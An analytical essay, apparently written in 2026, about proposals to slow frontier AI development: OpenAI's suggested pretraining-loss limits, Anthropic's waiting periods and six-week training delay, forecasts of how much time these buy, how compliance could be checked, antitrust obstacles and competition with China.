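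He was in a hurry because pretraining loss is falling quickly. In *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (2026), Faisal reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and is below 0.8 for more recent models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate that the loss has fallen by 0.156 a year since early 2026, about seven times the earlier rate of 0.022. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, and one OpenAI model has already reached 0.76. Getting from there to 0.70 would take less than five months at the recent rate, compared with nearly three years at the old one.

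He proposed that developers commit to "common limits", based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until researchers had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as replacing today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

Anthropic replied within two weeks. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve "in kind" and said he was eager to work on shared measures, though he saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The exchange is small, but it is encouraging given Anthropic's history of distrusting OpenAI.

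By then Amodei had published his second essay, in which he outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. For the speed limit, he suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait on its own.

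Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to alignment and related projects. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

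### How much time the measures buy

Anthropic's six-week delay in training will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it is slightly too low. The effect is shorter than the delay because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, as does its rivals' research.

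The waiting periods would slow progress more. If Anthropic kept to a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, Lifland expects that AI research would be fully automated about two weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two sets of estimates agree partly because they share a model, and Lifland stresses that the model's results are uncertain. But the estimates would have to be too low by a large factor for these measures to gain the year or two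 that Amodei wanted.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compared the first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he changes the 50 to 85. His complaint that the commitments are small is fair, but they may still be useful as practice, since a company that has never tried a waiting period will not know how to run a longer one.

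Anthropic lost time to the delay while its best model ranked first, which fits its promise to delay when it leads. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley guesses that Anthropic felt able to slow down because Chinese companies were falling behind and OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems. If so, the fear of a careless winner weakened as rivals became less threatening, as the timed race predicts. But RogerDearnaley is an outsider, and Amodei says instead that Anthropic delayed to meet a higher standard.

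### What somebody would have to check

Another commenter, Archimedes, asks how anyone could tell whether the delay is real. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and now be using its computers for the next stage of training, as it would have done anyway. Someone suggests in reply that an employee would expose a fake pause. A better check would be for evaluators inside the company to compare its earlier training schedule with records of what its computers did from November to January.

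A waiting period needs closer supervision. Evaluators would have to see which models employees and AI agents used for research, and decide whether each task improved capabilities or safety, even though the same code can do both. Somebody would also have to decide when a new model is capable enough for the wait to apply, or a company could avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements.

The labs do not yet measure loss in the same way, so a numerical limit on it is less simple than it looks. OpenAI tested its models on text from its own codebase. Models also read text in pieces called tokens, and *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. This makes each token easier to predict, so comparing loss per token would make Anthropic's models look more advanced. An evaluator could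 solve both problems by testing every lab's models on the same secret text and measuring loss per character.

A limit on loss would still leave gaps. A lab could obey it and still make its models more capable through reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code, because loss does not depend on that stage. A lab could also cheat by training a model that predicts ordinary text badly, and so seems weaker than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "Z". They would welcome a limit on loss, but think other ways of pacing would work better.

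Any of these checks could also conflict with antitrust law if the labs agree on limits among themselves. Felstead thinks that a coordinated pause might be the most useful safety measure available, but that a court could easily treat it as a restriction of output. An existing statute protects some joint research but excludes such agreements. Felstead suggests that Congress could extend it to pauses that demonstrably reduce risk, with time limits and outside review. Limits that each lab adopts separately, as Pachocki proposes, are probably safer legally, but a lab can also abandon them on its own.

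### Rivals outside the agreement

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the most capable firm. If Alder and Cedar slow down and Birch passes them, the danger depends on Birch, and the slowdown has only postponed the problem. A voluntary agreement therefore lasts only as long as its members stay ahead of every firm that refuses to join.

A law could require every company in one country to slow down, which is one reason Amodei wants legislation, but an American law would not bind Chinese companies. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so if they all slowed down for six weeks, they could lose between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. A slowdown of a year or two, which he thinks would greatly reduce the risk, could use up all of it.

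Amodei proposes restricting China's access to AI chips while seeking an agreement with its government. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Slowing down for a month may also shorten the American lead by less than a month. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow China too, partly because the American models that Chinese companies exploit would be less capable. That is plausible for companies that train on Claude's or ChatGPT's answers, but the effect would end once they caught up.

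Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. Amodei would keep building during the negotiations, which protects the lead if China refuses but gives China less evidence that American companies would ever give it up.
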